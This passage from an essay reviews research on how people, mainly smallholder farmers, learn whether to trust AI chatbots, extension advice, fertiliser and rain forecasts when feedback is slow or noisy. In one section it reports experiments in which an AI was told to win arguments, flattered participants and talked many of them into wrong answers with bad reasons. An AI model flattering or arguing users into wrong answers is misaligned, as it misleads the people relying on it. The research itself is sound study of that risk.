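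Feedback can also raise reliance, as Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) found in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* In two online experiments with 800 and 711 people, participants estimated how likely it was that couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimates for the same couples and could revise their own. Participants who learned what the couple had actually decided after each revision gave the AI's estimates more weight than those who did not, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations of how the AI made its predictions had smaller and less reliable effects.

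The two sets of results are compatible. The dating AI was more accurate than its users on average, so the outcomes tended to favour it, and participants had room to rely on it more. In the quizzes, reliance began so high that bad results could lower it much more than good results could raise it. The dating outcomes were also noisy, as harvests are, because one couple's choice is weak evidence on whether 60% or 70% was the better estimate. But participants saw ten outcomes in one sitting, whereas ten harvests would take a decade. Feedback and explanations both improved accuracy only modestly, so predictions did not improve as much as reliance increased.

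How much a farmer trusts AI advice at first may also depend on how she feels about AI in general, as it seemed to for the more anxious German farmers in Massfeller and colleagues' survey. A farmer who starts out sceptical of a good chatbot has the opposite problem from the students. If she never follows its advice, she may never see a harvest that would change her mind.

### Fluent arguments

How an AI presents its advice can matter as much as its record. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students saw only a one-line message stating which answer the AI considered correct. In the fifth round, 17% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who could discuss the question with the AI. The message and the conversation recommended the same wrong answer, but the conversation also gave bad reasons for it.

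Feedback reduced reliance on the one-line messages too. With feedback, 25% of students followed an adviser that had been right and 6% followed one that had been wrong. Without it, the figures were 19% and 16%. So reliance is less well calibrated without feedback whether or not the advice comes from a chatbot, but a chatbot's arguments make people follow bad advice more often.

Across all four experiments, the AI was more likely to win a disagreement if it flattered the participant. This held when the researchers looked only at the AI's opening message and accounted for what the participant had written first. They did not randomly assign flattery, though, so they can't be sure that it caused people to switch. Of the two models they used, the newer one, GPT-5, flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

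Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat less likely to be persuaded. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than other students, even though they had answered more of the original questions correctly. If the same is true of farmers, long experience may protect them less than a habit of asking for the reasons behind advice.

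### Compared with human advisers

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and had some discuss the questions with GPT-5 and others with another participant. Everyone got feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up with the AI's assigned answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's 65% of the time. A perfect record also helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisers. In the fifth conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time, while the human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%.

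These human advisers were strangers who had just taken the same quiz, and in about half of the conversations they had to argue against the answer they had given. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI, and one told a partner that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Feedback could confirm that such an adviser had been right, but the explanation might still leave a participant doubting that the adviser knew why. A good extension agent who knows the district's soils could do much better.

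These experiments may not apply to farming for other reasons too. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, and people now use newer models than GPT-5. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and everyone in the fourth received feedback, so the finding that people fail to adjust without feedback comes only from students. All five conversations took place in one session, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. The AI was also instructed to win the argument. A farm chatbot that gets a dose wrong by accident might defend it less stubbornly if a farmer objects, though the farmer might not object at all.

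### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

People who can't see results often compare the advice with what they already think. Lu and Yin (2021) tested this in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, using another speed-dating task. Participants made 30 predictions with help from an AI and, in the first experiment, never learned whether it was right. The first 20 were cases where most people confidently give the same answer. The AI agreed with that answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group. The more often it agreed, the more participants relied on it in the last ten cases.

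In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants the AI's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 cases. Reliance then depended mostly on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a clear effect. People seem to use agreement when they lack better information. The Busia farmer has no accuracy figure for her chatbot, so she is likely to keep judging it by whether it agrees with her.

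How much agreement can tell her depends on how often she is right herself. Suppose a question has two possible answers, she is right with probability *p*, the adviser is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

probability of agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If she is right 90% of the time, she will agree with a 70% adviser on 66% of questions and with a coin toss on 50%. By the same calculation as for harvests, she would need about 57 questions to tell the two apart at odds of 20 to 1, and she could ask a chatbot that many in an afternoon. She would need only 36 results that showed whether the advice was right, but those come once a year.

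If a farmer is right only half the time, she will agree with every adviser half the time, so agreement doesn't help her judge them. Feeling confident doesn't guarantee that she is right more often. In the quizzes that Jones and colleagues used, 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who is right 55% of the time would agree with a 70% adviser on 52% of questions and would need about 3,700 questions to test the adviser. The researchers had chosen questions that mislead people, so a farmer asking about her own crops would probably do better. But she should test the chatbot on things she has good reason to know, such as which pests attack maize locally, rather than on things she just feels sure about.

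In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested within three years. On ten hard cases, where people are unsure, the AI agreed with a participant's own prediction nine times, five times or once. The amount of agreement made little difference to how much participants relied on the AI later. They were right on only 45% of the hard cases, so by the formula above they were correct to ignore the agreement. However, participants who got no feedback became more confident in their predictions when the AI agreed with them more often. A farmer could likewise learn nothing about her fertiliser from a chatbot but become surer of the dose she already had in mind.

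Agreement is also misleading when two advisers' errors have a common source. If a farmer had learned the Kenyan government's money-losing package of seed and fertiliser from an extension agent, and a chatbot from government leaflets, they would agree completely and both be wrong. Lu and Yin warn that people may over-rely on an AI that shares their biases and under-rely on one that could correct them. A chatbot may also simply go along with what the farmer has told it, so she would learn more by asking how much fertiliser to use than by asking whether 20 kg is enough.

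### Judging the advice itself

Two older lines of research found that people can tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Jones and colleagues had expected a similar result, so they discuss both. In experiments that Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published in 2000, people guessed the dates of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution, and received advice in the form of a best guess and a range. An adviser who put the signing in 1450 was obviously ignorant. One who said 1778 seemed competent, because that was close to what people half remembered. An adviser who gave a range of 900 years was admitting that they didn't know.

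Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung found in 2021 that people trusted advisers more when the advisers confidently agreed with them. Agreement is a useful cue as long as the shared answers tend to be correct. Jones and colleagues removed this cue by making participants wrong on half of the first four questions and having the AI agree with them on half. They also asked questions with only two possible answers, so participants could not identify a bad AI by an implausible answer. Their results therefore apply when these cues are missing, and people may do better where the cues exist.

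A fertiliser dose is a number, so the farmer can use the first kind of cue. If the chatbot recommended 500 kg for her acre, she would know at once that something was wrong. If it recommended 50 kg when 35 kg would pay better, the answer would look sensible. By checking plausibility, she can therefore catch roughly the same errors that a few harvests would reveal, but before she has paid for the fertiliser. She would still miss the errors that would take decades of harvests to show up.

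Even in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people could tell correct advice from incorrect advice to some extent. In the conversations where the AI's record could not have influenced the result, it won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the correct answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. Nearly all of this gap came from people who were sure of their own answer. The estimated gap was about 17 percentage points for people with 90% confidence and only about one point for those with 50%. People who were sure and right were harder to talk out of their answer, presumably because they knew enough to find fault with a bad argument. Correct and incorrect advice were about equally persuasive in the one-line messages, which gave people no argument to examine.

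Professionals can sometimes distinguish correct AI advice from incorrect advice before they know the outcome. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), participants, most of them nurses, rated their trust in an AI's recommendation before learning whether it was correct. They trusted incorrect recommendations much less than correct ones. They received feedback after each case, so earlier cases may have helped them judge later ones. The study measured trust, which may differ from how often they would have followed the advice.

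Knowledge of the subject seems to make this possible, and it varies from question to question. The Busia farmer knows which corner of her field floods, so she can challenge a chatbot that tells her to plant there. She probably doesn't know how much nitrogen her soil lacks, so she has good reason to ask but can't judge the answer.

### When people notice errors but still follow

People sometimes sense that an adviser is unreliable without relying on it any less. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students without feedback correctly judged that the accurate AI had made fewer false statements than the others, but they followed all three equally often. Even with feedback, students in the first experiment rated the reliability of the always-wrong AI at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them then took its advice.

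*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports a similar gap. With what looked like AI advice, 131 people sorted either geometric forms by shape and colour or pictures by whether they were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% before returning to 90%. Participants apparently got feedback only while practising, yet they noticed the decline. Their trust fell and their distrust rose, but only after accuracy had dropped below 75%. The paper's abstract reverses the direction of the change, but its results show that trust fell, and Peters also describes the fall in a summary by TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study.

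Participants' trust did not recover when the advice improved, but their reliance on it apparently did, since they performed as well with the advice at the end as they had at the beginning. Relying on it was reasonable because the advice was good again. A survey of trust at that point would have been a poor guide to how people were using the advice.

These participants were also fairly good at telling right advice from wrong. When the advice contradicted their answer from an earlier session without AI, they switched to it 74% of the time if it was right and 35% if it was wrong. They could compare the advice with their own view of each image, as a farmer can with a familiar pest.

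Half of the participants had read a warning to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice. The warning barely reduced the harm from wrong advice and slightly reduced the benefit from right advice. Liu's reanalysis of an experiment on judging art points to the same trade-off, since participants who did better when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct. However, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI. In one of its experiments, 93% of participants who were warned said they noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the rest.

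In the same experiment, people who had accepted more of the biased advice also rated the AI as more helpful. They may have accepted the advice because they already found the AI helpful, or accepting it may have raised their opinion of the AI. If the second explanation is right, a farmer who has already spread the dose the chatbot recommended may think better of the advice by June, two months before the harvest.

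## How people explain a late outcome

In August the Busia farmer fills six sacks of maize, fewer than she had hoped. To learn about the chatbot from this harvest, she has to remember what it recommended in May and whether she did it. She then has to separate the effect of the dose from the effects of rain, weeds and pests, and imagine how many sacks a different dose would have produced. People make mistakes at each of these steps, and some of their mistakes persist even with experience.

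### Remembering the advice and what she did

A farmer may still have the chatbot's exact words on her phone, whereas an uncle's spoken advice leaves no record. If she relies on memory, the harvest can change what she remembers. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth showed this in 1975 with people who had estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, people tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. After a poor harvest of six sacks, the farmer may likewise remember doubting a dose that she was happy with in May.

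The farmer may also not know whether she followed the advice. The chatbot gave the amount of fertiliser in kilograms per acre, but she spread it by the spoonful and may have run short in the last rows.

Farmers can go years without noticing parts of their own practice. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, studied seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, who tie pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines in shallow water and harvest them 35 to 40 days later. The average farmer had grown seaweed for 18 years, which could mean well over a hundred harvests. Nearly all of the 489 farmers surveyed could state the distance between their lines, but 86% could not give the usual size of their pods, and 87% would not even guess at the best size.

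Pod size mattered a good deal. The economists ran trials with 117 farmers on their own plots. For 65 of them, they sorted the pods each farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and grew each group on separate lines. The median farmer stood to earn about 7% more by always using the best of the three sizes than with his average size, and 23% more than with his worst. For the other 52, they tried a wider range of sizes, and the median gain over the farmer's usual size was 38%. These gains are predictions from one trial and assume steady prices. The researchers also compared two distances between pods, which farmers did keep track of, and most farmers were already using the better one.

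Hanna and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which a farmer must spend effort on each input he tracks. Because yield depends on many inputs, he tracks only those he thinks likely enough to matter. If he wrongly believes that pod size is unimportant, he cuts pods of many sizes without noticing their size. He then cannot connect size with yield, so he keeps the belief however many harvests he sees. The resulting loss can be far larger than the effort he saved.

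The farmers in the trials helped to plant, weigh and harvest the pods, so they had seen all the raw results. When surveyed afterwards, they had not significantly changed their pod sizes compared with a control group. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table of the returns on his own plot, with the best method marked. Two months later, the farmers' pods were about 7 g heavier relative to the control group's. The average pod had weighed 106 g before the study. The share of farmers who reported changing a technique was 16 percentage points higher than in the control group, where it was 11%.

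The 7 g is weak evidence by itself, because it passes only a lenient statistical test and fails even that once the analysis allows for fixed differences between farmers. The change from before the table to after it is stronger evidence. Farmers whom the researchers told to use larger pods appear to have enlarged them somewhat after the trial alone, which does not quite fit the model.

Seaweed farmers get a result every five or six weeks, so slow feedback cannot explain what they missed. If the Busia farmer doesn't keep track of her dose, more frequent harvests would not help her judge the chatbot's advice about it. A chatbot that recorded what she applied and what she harvested could give her the kind of table the seaweed farmers received, and she might find that table more persuasive than further advice. Only about 10% of the seaweed farmers said they would change their methods on the advice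 of a friend, the government or a charity, but about 40% said they would because of results on other plots.

### Bad luck that looks like bad fertiliser

Even if the farmer remembers the advice and knows she followed it, she still has to decide whether the dose or something else caused the poor harvest. Hoel, Michelson and colleagues (2024) study the same problem with fertiliser quality in *Misattribution prevents learning*. Good fertiliser sometimes gives a poor yield and bad fertiliser sometimes gives a decent one, so their yields overlap. A farmer whose harvest falls in the overlap can mistake bad luck or bad management for bad fertiliser.

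Economists call something an experience good if buyers can judge its quality by using it, as they can with a mango. Buyers may be unable to judge a credence good, such as a car repair, even after using it. Hoel and colleagues argue that fertiliser is a credence good, though farmers treat it as an experience good. Advice on fertiliser is probably a credence good too, since a farmer would judge it by the same harvest.

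One of the article's authors had developed a version of the model in his master's thesis, *Ambiguity and Credence Quality* (Norton 2020). In it, a simulated farmer watches the harvests of 52 neighbours who use fertiliser. Their yields average 1.82 tonnes per hectare with a standard deviation of 0.53, figures taken from the Ugandan trials by Bold and colleagues. All the fertiliser is good, but the farmer doesn't know this. She blames bad fertiliser for any yield in roughly the lowest 15%, credits good fertiliser for any yield above a higher threshold, and ignores those in between.

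She also starts with nine beliefs about how much of the fertiliser is good, because dealers, newspapers and neighbours have told her different things. After each season she updates the beliefs that fit the harvests reasonably well and sets the others aside, though she can return to them later. Norton ran each version of the model 1,000 times, with 25 seasons in each run.

| Version of the simulation | Share of fertiliser the farmer believes is good after 25 seasons |
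|---|---|
| Basic version | 76% |
| A subsidy raises the number of neighbours using fertiliser from 52 to 78 | 76% |
| An information campaign removes her four most pessimistic starting beliefs | 76% |
| Advice for each plot makes her blame only the lowest 10% of yields | 82% |
| She starts with one open-minded belief instead of nine | 83% |
| She never blames the fertiliser for a poor yield | 99% |

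*Averages from the simulations by Norton. The correct answer is 100%.*

Observing more neighbours barely helps, because the farmer misreads their harvests in the same way. In a simpler case, if a farmer blames the fertiliser for 15 harvests in every 100 and credits it for the other 85, she will come to believe that 85% of the fertiliser is good, however many harvests she sees. If she cautiously ignores 40 middling harvests among those 85, she is left with 15 against 45 and her estimate falls to 75%, which is a larger error.

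The farmer in the last row would also become 99% confident in a market full of diluted fertiliser, because she counts good yields in the fertiliser's favour and never counts poor yields against it. To judge correctly, a farmer has to count poor yields too, but only to the extent that they are more likely with bad fertiliser than with good.

Norton also surveyed 348 maize farmers in 18 villages in Tanzania's Morogoro region. On average, they believed 66% of the fertiliser in their local market was good, but laboratory tests of more than 800 samples from the region had found almost no problems. When he offered them urea for real money, they bid 46% more per kilogram for a bag they knew a laboratory had tested than for one from the local market, even though all the bags held the same tested urea.

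Only about a third of these farmers had ever bought fertiliser, so most of them could not have formed their suspicions by misreading their own harvests. They may have misread their neighbours' harvests, as the simulated farmer does, or heard stories. In discussion groups, farmers described fertiliser only as good or bad. An official at Tanzania's fertiliser regulator told Norton about tobacco farmers who complained of fake fertiliser after their plants became yellow and stunted. The official went to test the fertiliser and found it was pure.

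If farmers mistake bad weather for bad fertiliser, those in places with less predictable rain should be more suspicious of fertiliser. Norton found this pattern among 1,341 farmers in Uganda. Farmers thought a smaller share of the local fertiliser was good where daily rainfall in the growing seasons had varied more over the previous 30 years. But the relationship accounts for at most 2% of the differences in farmers' beliefs, and places with erratic rain may also have poorer markets.

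### Whether the fertiliser was bad

Economists have disagreed about whether the fertiliser that farmers suspect is actually bad. The 31% shortfall that Bold and colleagues found in Ugandan urea is an average over 369 samples from 129 shops. No sample was at full strength, and a higher price did not mean better quality. In a follow-up, they tested 126 samples of DAP, which supplies nitrogen and phosphorus, and found an average shortfall of about 26%. On these figures, a Ugandan farmer who blamed the fertiliser for a poor harvest would often have been right.

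*Misperceived quality* (Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues, 2020) found that fertiliser in Tanzania met industry standards. Much of it looked degraded, and farmers seemed to judge its nutrient content by its appearance.

The Tanzanian researchers nearly reached the opposite conclusion, according to *Devil in the details*, by Karachiwalla, Lybbert and colleagues. An East African laboratory tested 421 urea samples and reported large nitrogen shortfalls, with some samples below 30% instead of the standard 46%. But the team had also sent a random tenth of the samples to a laboratory in the United States, which found no shortfalls. After the researchers worked with the first laboratory to calibrate its instruments, it ran a second round of tests, and nearly every sample met the standard. Another team's first results in Uganda also showed large shortfalls, which disappeared when the team had the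 urea retested.

Karachiwalla and colleagues therefore doubt the result from Bold and colleagues, who used a single laboratory. The laboratory tested each sample three times, but the article reports only the averages, not how far the three readings differed. The critics add that diluting urea would bring little profit, since its granules are so uniform that few cheap additives would fool a buyer. In the study's favour, the same laboratory measured the correct 46% in urea that the researchers had bought from a wholesaler, and a simple calibration fault should have shown up there too. The field trials can't show whether the laboratory's result was right, because the researchers diluted the urea for those plots themselves.

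Most of the evidence now suggests that urea is good quality. *Non-Labor Input Quality and Small Farms in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Michelson, Gourlay and Wollburg, 2022) reviews the tests and concludes that urea is very rarely short of nitrogen. It reports more problems, mostly modest, in fertilisers that combine several nutrients, and serious problems in some packaged weedkiller. In Uganda, the International Fertilizer Development Center's *Fertilizer Quality Assessment in Markets of Uganda* reports too little nitrogen in 13% of samples of one blend and 27% of another, but in none of the DAP, which contradicts the follow-up by Bold and colleagues. A farmer who has bought bad weedkiller therefore has some reason to suspect urea from the same shop, even if the urea is fine.

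Telling farmers the test results does help. In a randomised trial in Tanzania, Michelson, Magomba and Maertens (*Restoring Trust*, 2024) told sellers and farmers in some markets that the urea there had tested well. At the start, 80% of farmers said they believed fertiliser was of bad quality. The information improved their opinion of it, and they bought and used more.

Norton's simulated information campaign had almost no effect, but Norton measured beliefs after 25 seasons in which farmers blamed the fertiliser for poor harvests. Both results could be right if the effect of good news fades. If a developer published a farm chatbot's accuracy, farmers' confidence might likewise rise at first and then fall after each dry year.

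### Two advisers and one score

Blame is harder to assign when a farmer has used more than one adviser. She might take her sowing date from an extension agent and her fertiliser dose from a chatbot, and in August she has only one harvest to judge them both by.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a similar problem with a naval battle game. The player had five aircraft and up to seven minutes to defend one aircraft carrier and attack another. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend and a second recommended how many should attack. The player then had 30 seconds to decide. Thirty people each played six games, and the analysis covers 26 of those people.

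Neither adviser was ideal. The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy appeared, but players scored better when they waited and sent them gradually. The attack adviser favoured attacking early, though attack timing affected the score less. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next one but left their defence unchanged. After a good game, they mostly kept the same timing. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their strategy, perhaps because holding aircraft back seemed the obvious way to be safer.

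Severe losses also made players more cautious overall. They shifted towards defence more after scores of −4 or worse than after scores of +4 or better. With milder wins and losses, the difference could have been due to chance.

The study gives only indirect evidence about blame. After each game, the researchers asked players whether either adviser had made a completely wrong suggestion, but they did not analyse the answers. Instead, they inferred blame from what players changed. They identified the best strategy from the scores in these same games and did not prove that it was the best possible. Game difficulty and the quality of the AI also varied.

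The study also can't show that delay caused the mistakes, because no group of players learned the effect of each move straight away. Players could watch a running score, so the feedback wasn't fully delayed. The 26 people played six games each, which gives at most 130 pairs of consecutive games, a small number for comparing several strategies after wins and losses.

Blame could be easier or harder to assign after a season than after a seven-minute delay. The players could probably remember most of their moves, and they could try a new strategy within minutes, while a farmer has forgotten more by August and has to allow for the weather. But she has months to think about what went wrong, and she can inspect the field and talk to other people, whereas the players were always short of time. The game makes it plausible that farmers sometimes correct the wrong thing after a bad season, but it doesn't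 measure how often. The seaweed study is better evidence that farmers overlook causes, because it followed experienced people growing real crops for a living.

### The advice she turned down

Even if the farmer remembers everything and allows correctly for the rain, she still has to estimate what a different dose would have produced. Last year's harvest is the obvious guide, but it can mislead her when the weather differs. Suppose she filled eight sacks last year with her own dose and six this year with the chatbot's. She might conclude that the chatbot's advice lost her two sacks. But if this year's drought would have cut the harvest from her own dose to five sacks, the advice gained her one.

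Unrealistic hopes also distort the comparison, because a farmer who expects her harvest to double will count a gain of 30% as a failure. The Tanzanian farmers Norton surveyed expected an acre to yield 834 kg of maize without fertiliser and 1,746 kg with fertiliser from the local market. Fertiliser dealers told him that some customers chose products after seeing the companies' trial plots, without realising that those plots also had the best seed, pesticides and care.

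People see the outcomes of what they did but rarely of what they decided against, so someone who rejects advice usually doesn't learn how it would have turned out. The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth analysed the effects of this selective feedback in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978). An employer, for example, sees how the applicants he hired turn out but not how the ones he rejected would have done. If most applicants are capable, most of those he hires will do well even if he chooses badly, and he will think he is a good judge of people.

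The same thing can happen with farm advice. Suppose that over the years a chatbot suggests 40 changes to a farmer, such as a new variety or wider spacing. She tries the 20 that appeal to her and rejects the rest, and she can always tell whether a change she tried was an improvement.

| | Better than her usual practice | No better |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions she tried | 14 | 6 |
| Suggestions she rejected | 14 (never seen) | 6 (never seen) |

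The 20 suggestions she rejected were as good as the 20 she tried, so she would have done equally well by tossing a coin. But she sees 14 successes in 20 and may feel that she is good at choosing which advice to take. If she had tried all 40, she would have found 14 more improvements.

If just four of the rejected suggestions had been improvements, she would still have seen 14 successes. But only 18 of the chatbot's 40 suggestions would have been improvements, compared with 28 in the table, and she would have been an excellent judge of them. She therefore can't tell from the results she sees whether the chatbot gives good advice or she is good at spotting its mistakes.

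Einhorn and Hogarth also pointed out that acting on a judgement can help make it come true. An employer may train the people he hires, which improves their work and seems to confirm his choice. A farmer who has high hopes for a new spacing may weed those rows more often, and then credit the spacing with the extra maize.

Selective feedback matters less for advice that a farmer can check without following it, such as a rain forecast. It matters most when she follows a chatbot only when it agrees with her. She then learns from her harvests how well her own ideas work, but almost nothing about whether to follow the chatbot when it disagrees.

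The seaweed farmers had a different problem. They already had pods of many sizes in the water but failed to notice which grew best, so a summary of their own results could help them. Hanna and colleagues contrast this with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a player keeps a wrong belief about a machine because she has hardly ever tried it. A summary can't help a farmer who has never tried the advice she doubts. She would have to follow some of it, perhaps on a few rows beside her usual crop. Ideally she would toss a coin to choose which rejected suggestions to test, because the ones that tempt her most may not be typical.

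## How a visible error changes trust

Some errors are easier to see than a badly chosen fertiliser dose. Suppose the Busia farmer hears that there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, puts off spraying her maize, and the day stays dry. She has lost a day's work and will probably say the forecast was wrong. But even with a good forecaster, about three in ten such days should stay dry. Only a long run of forecasts can show that the percentages are off. If it rained on all of 100 days with a 70% forecast, for example, the forecaster would be understating the chance of rain.

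The dry day is still slight evidence against the forecaster. Suppose she suspects that rain falls on only half the days for which this forecaster gives a 70% chance. A dry day should then multiply her odds in the forecaster's favour by 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6, the same small step as for one wrong piece of sowing advice. A dry day after a 95% forecast would do far more damage, multiplying them by 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1, if she had the same suspicion about those forecasts. Someone who remembers forecasts only as right or wrong would treat the two dry days alike.

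### Coffee farmers and a game of chance

Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, studied how coffee farmers in the Indian state of Karnataka react to forecast errors. In July and August 2023, 1,212 farmers played games with made-up rain forecasts. In one game they advised a trader on which of two village markets to visit. A trader selling hot tea wanted rain, for example, and the forecast might give a 60% chance of it in one village and 90% in the other. The farmers then staked between one and five points on their choice. A computer drew the weather at random using the forecast probabilities, so a 90% forecast failed one time in ten on average. These failures were due to chance and didn't make the next forecast any less reliable.

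Farmers reacted to the failures anyway. They picked the better market 87.5% of the time after a forecast had come true, and about 3 percentage points less often after one had failed. They also staked 0.2 to 0.3 points less, from an average of 4.2. These effects are small, but the ideal response was no change. Farmers who had chosen well were even told that their advice was good despite the result. But a little caution was not absurd, because they had no proof that the game was fair.

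At the end, the researchers measured how much each farmer would pay for a real forecast service. Farmers who had experienced a false alarm in the games offered about 2.7 rupees a month less, compared with an average offer of about 26. Some farmers had watched a short video on probability beforehand. According to PxD's *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making* (2024), they played better at first, but their advantage shrank once they experienced false alarms. PxD later ran the real service.

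### A call every five days

The service began in April 2024 and grew to over 27,000 farmers. Every five days, they received an automated phone call saying how much rain to expect over the next five days in an area about 18 km across. The researchers randomly chose some villages to also hear the chance of rain as a percentage. They could not randomise the forecast errors, but variation in the weather made them roughly random. They counted a false alarm when the forecast chance of rain was at least 50% and none fell, and then checked whether the farmer answered the next call.

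After a false alarm, farmers were 15% less likely to answer the service's calls, a fall of 9.2 percentage points from the usual rate of 60.6%. When the researchers compared each farmer only with the same farmer at other times, the fall was 4.5 points, or about 7%. PxD's *Lab-in-the-field and Weather Forecast Service Experiment with Coffee Farmers*, a registry entry on the study, gives only the smaller figure. That figure is probably safer, because farmers who received more false alarms may have differed from the rest in other ways. The answer rate also fell by 3.4 points after rain that the service had not forecast, but such misses were rare because most calls went out during the monsoon.

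Hearing the chance of rain as a percentage did not reduce the fall after a false alarm, which was 9.8 points in villages that heard the percentage and 8.3 points in villages that heard only the amount of rain. The reaction was stronger among farmers with more to lose, such as those without working irrigation and those growing arabica, which is more sensitive to weather than robusta.

Farmers were more forgiving where rainfall had varied more since 2000, with a fall of 6.2 points compared with 11.1 elsewhere. But in Uganda, Norton found that farmers in places with erratic rain were more suspicious of fertiliser. Both patterns make sense if farmers readily blame unpredictable rain for a failed rain forecast but less readily for a poor harvest.

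The researchers also surveyed about 500 users, because answering the phone doesn't show that a user acted on the forecast. Among those whose latest forecast had been right, 54% said they had relied on the service for a farming decision in the past month. The share was 14.5 percentage points lower among those whose latest forecast had been a false alarm. The share who said they trusted the service was only 3 points lower in the false-alarm group, a difference that could be due to chance.

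### First impressions

Early errors did more harm than later ones. A later false alarm cut the answer rate by 12.9 points among farmers who had received at least one wrong forecast in their first five calls, compared with 8.3 points among those whose first five forecasts had all been right.

Surendra and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which trust is a number between 0 and 1. After forecast number *t*, it changes as follows:

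new trust = old trust + (θ ÷ *t*) × (result − old trust)

The result is 1 if the forecast was right and 0 if it was wrong, and θ sets how strongly people react. Because the step shrinks as *t* grows, an error on the first forecast moves trust much further than an error on the tenth. In the simulations, θ is 0.2 and trust starts at 0.5. If a forecaster gets nine of the first ten forecasts right, trust ends at 0.60 when the error comes first and 0.71 when it comes last. The order should make no difference to someone who knows that the forecaster's skill is constant, and it makes none in the formula when θ is 1.

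The 36% is less certain than one would expect from the number of farmers, because everyone in the same 18 km square received the same forecasts and much the same rain, and the study covered only 21 squares. Rain may also be easier to predict in the places where the first five forecasts were right. In a survey months later, farmers with an accurate start were 17 percentage points more likely to say they trusted the service, but no more likely to say they had relied on it.

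These first impressions also formed quickly. Five forecasts took less than a month, and a farmer who had been unlucky with one received another within days. An annual monsoon forecast or fertiliser dose takes five years to produce five results.

### Explaining that forecasts can fail

From August to October 2024, the service made six extra calls to farmers in randomly chosen villages. A recorded voice explained that an 80% chance of rain means rain eight times out of ten, and that the forecast would sometimes fail. The comparison covers 9,327 farmers.

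The explanations, which came in extra calls, slightly softened the reaction to errors, but farmers who got them had an overall answer rate about 3 percentage points lower. They also answered fewer of the ordinary calls with farming advice, and Surendra and colleagues suspect they were tired of the phone ringing. The study estimates that the explanations lowered the answer rate by 7.7 percentage points for a farmer whose forecasts had all been right. The estimated drop shrank as errors became more common and came close to zero only for a farmer whose forecasts had all been wrong, so the explanations did not raise the answer rate at any error rate.

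In a survey of 346 people, those who had received the explanations were also 8 percentage points less likely to say that they trusted forecasts in general. This may not be a bad result, because a farmer who has just learned that an event forecast at 80% may not happen has some reason to trust forecasts less, and she may use them better.

### Forecasts that deserved less trust

In the Karnataka games, farmers lost confidence in forecasts that were as accurate as before. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) tested what people do when the forecasts really are biased. The study recruited 2,000 people in the United Kingdom for an online game of ten "seasons", which took about ten minutes. In each season, players held 500 points and would lose them all if the weather turned extreme. They saw a forecast,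 said how much they would pay for protection, and then learned what the weather was.

For nine seasons, a third of the players got accurate forecasts, a third got forecasts that raised too many false alarms, and a third got forecasts that missed too many extreme seasons. In the tenth season, everyone got an accurate forecast without knowing it.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | How often an extreme season had followed a warning | Average offer in season ten after a warning | Average offer in season ten without a warning |
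|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | About 75% | 330 | 170 |
| Too many false alarms | About 40% | 305 | 170 |
| Too many missed alarms | About 20% | 349 | 202 |

*Offers are in points. The percentages follow from the shares of right and wrong forecasts that Hembach-Stunden and colleagues report.*

False alarms reduced what people would pay after a warning by only 25 points. Someone who knew the true odds and wanted the highest average payout would have offered about 160 points less, going from about 370 after a warning from the accurate system to 210 after one from the system with too many false alarms. Players who had seen many missed alarms paid more after a warning, even though the few warnings they had seen were mostly false. They seem to have concluded that the system understated danger in general.

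The farmers overreacted to bad luck, while the British players underreacted to a real bias. Neither group had much chance of telling bad luck from bias, because nine seasons are a short record and every forecast came with a believable percentage.

In an exploratory analysis, false alarms in the first three seasons affected offers in the tenth about as much as false alarms in the last three. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues take this as a sign that lost trust is hard to regain. But the players had no way of knowing that the system had just changed, and if it had not, giving old and new errors equal weight would have been a fair way to judge it.

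### Whether people punish machines more

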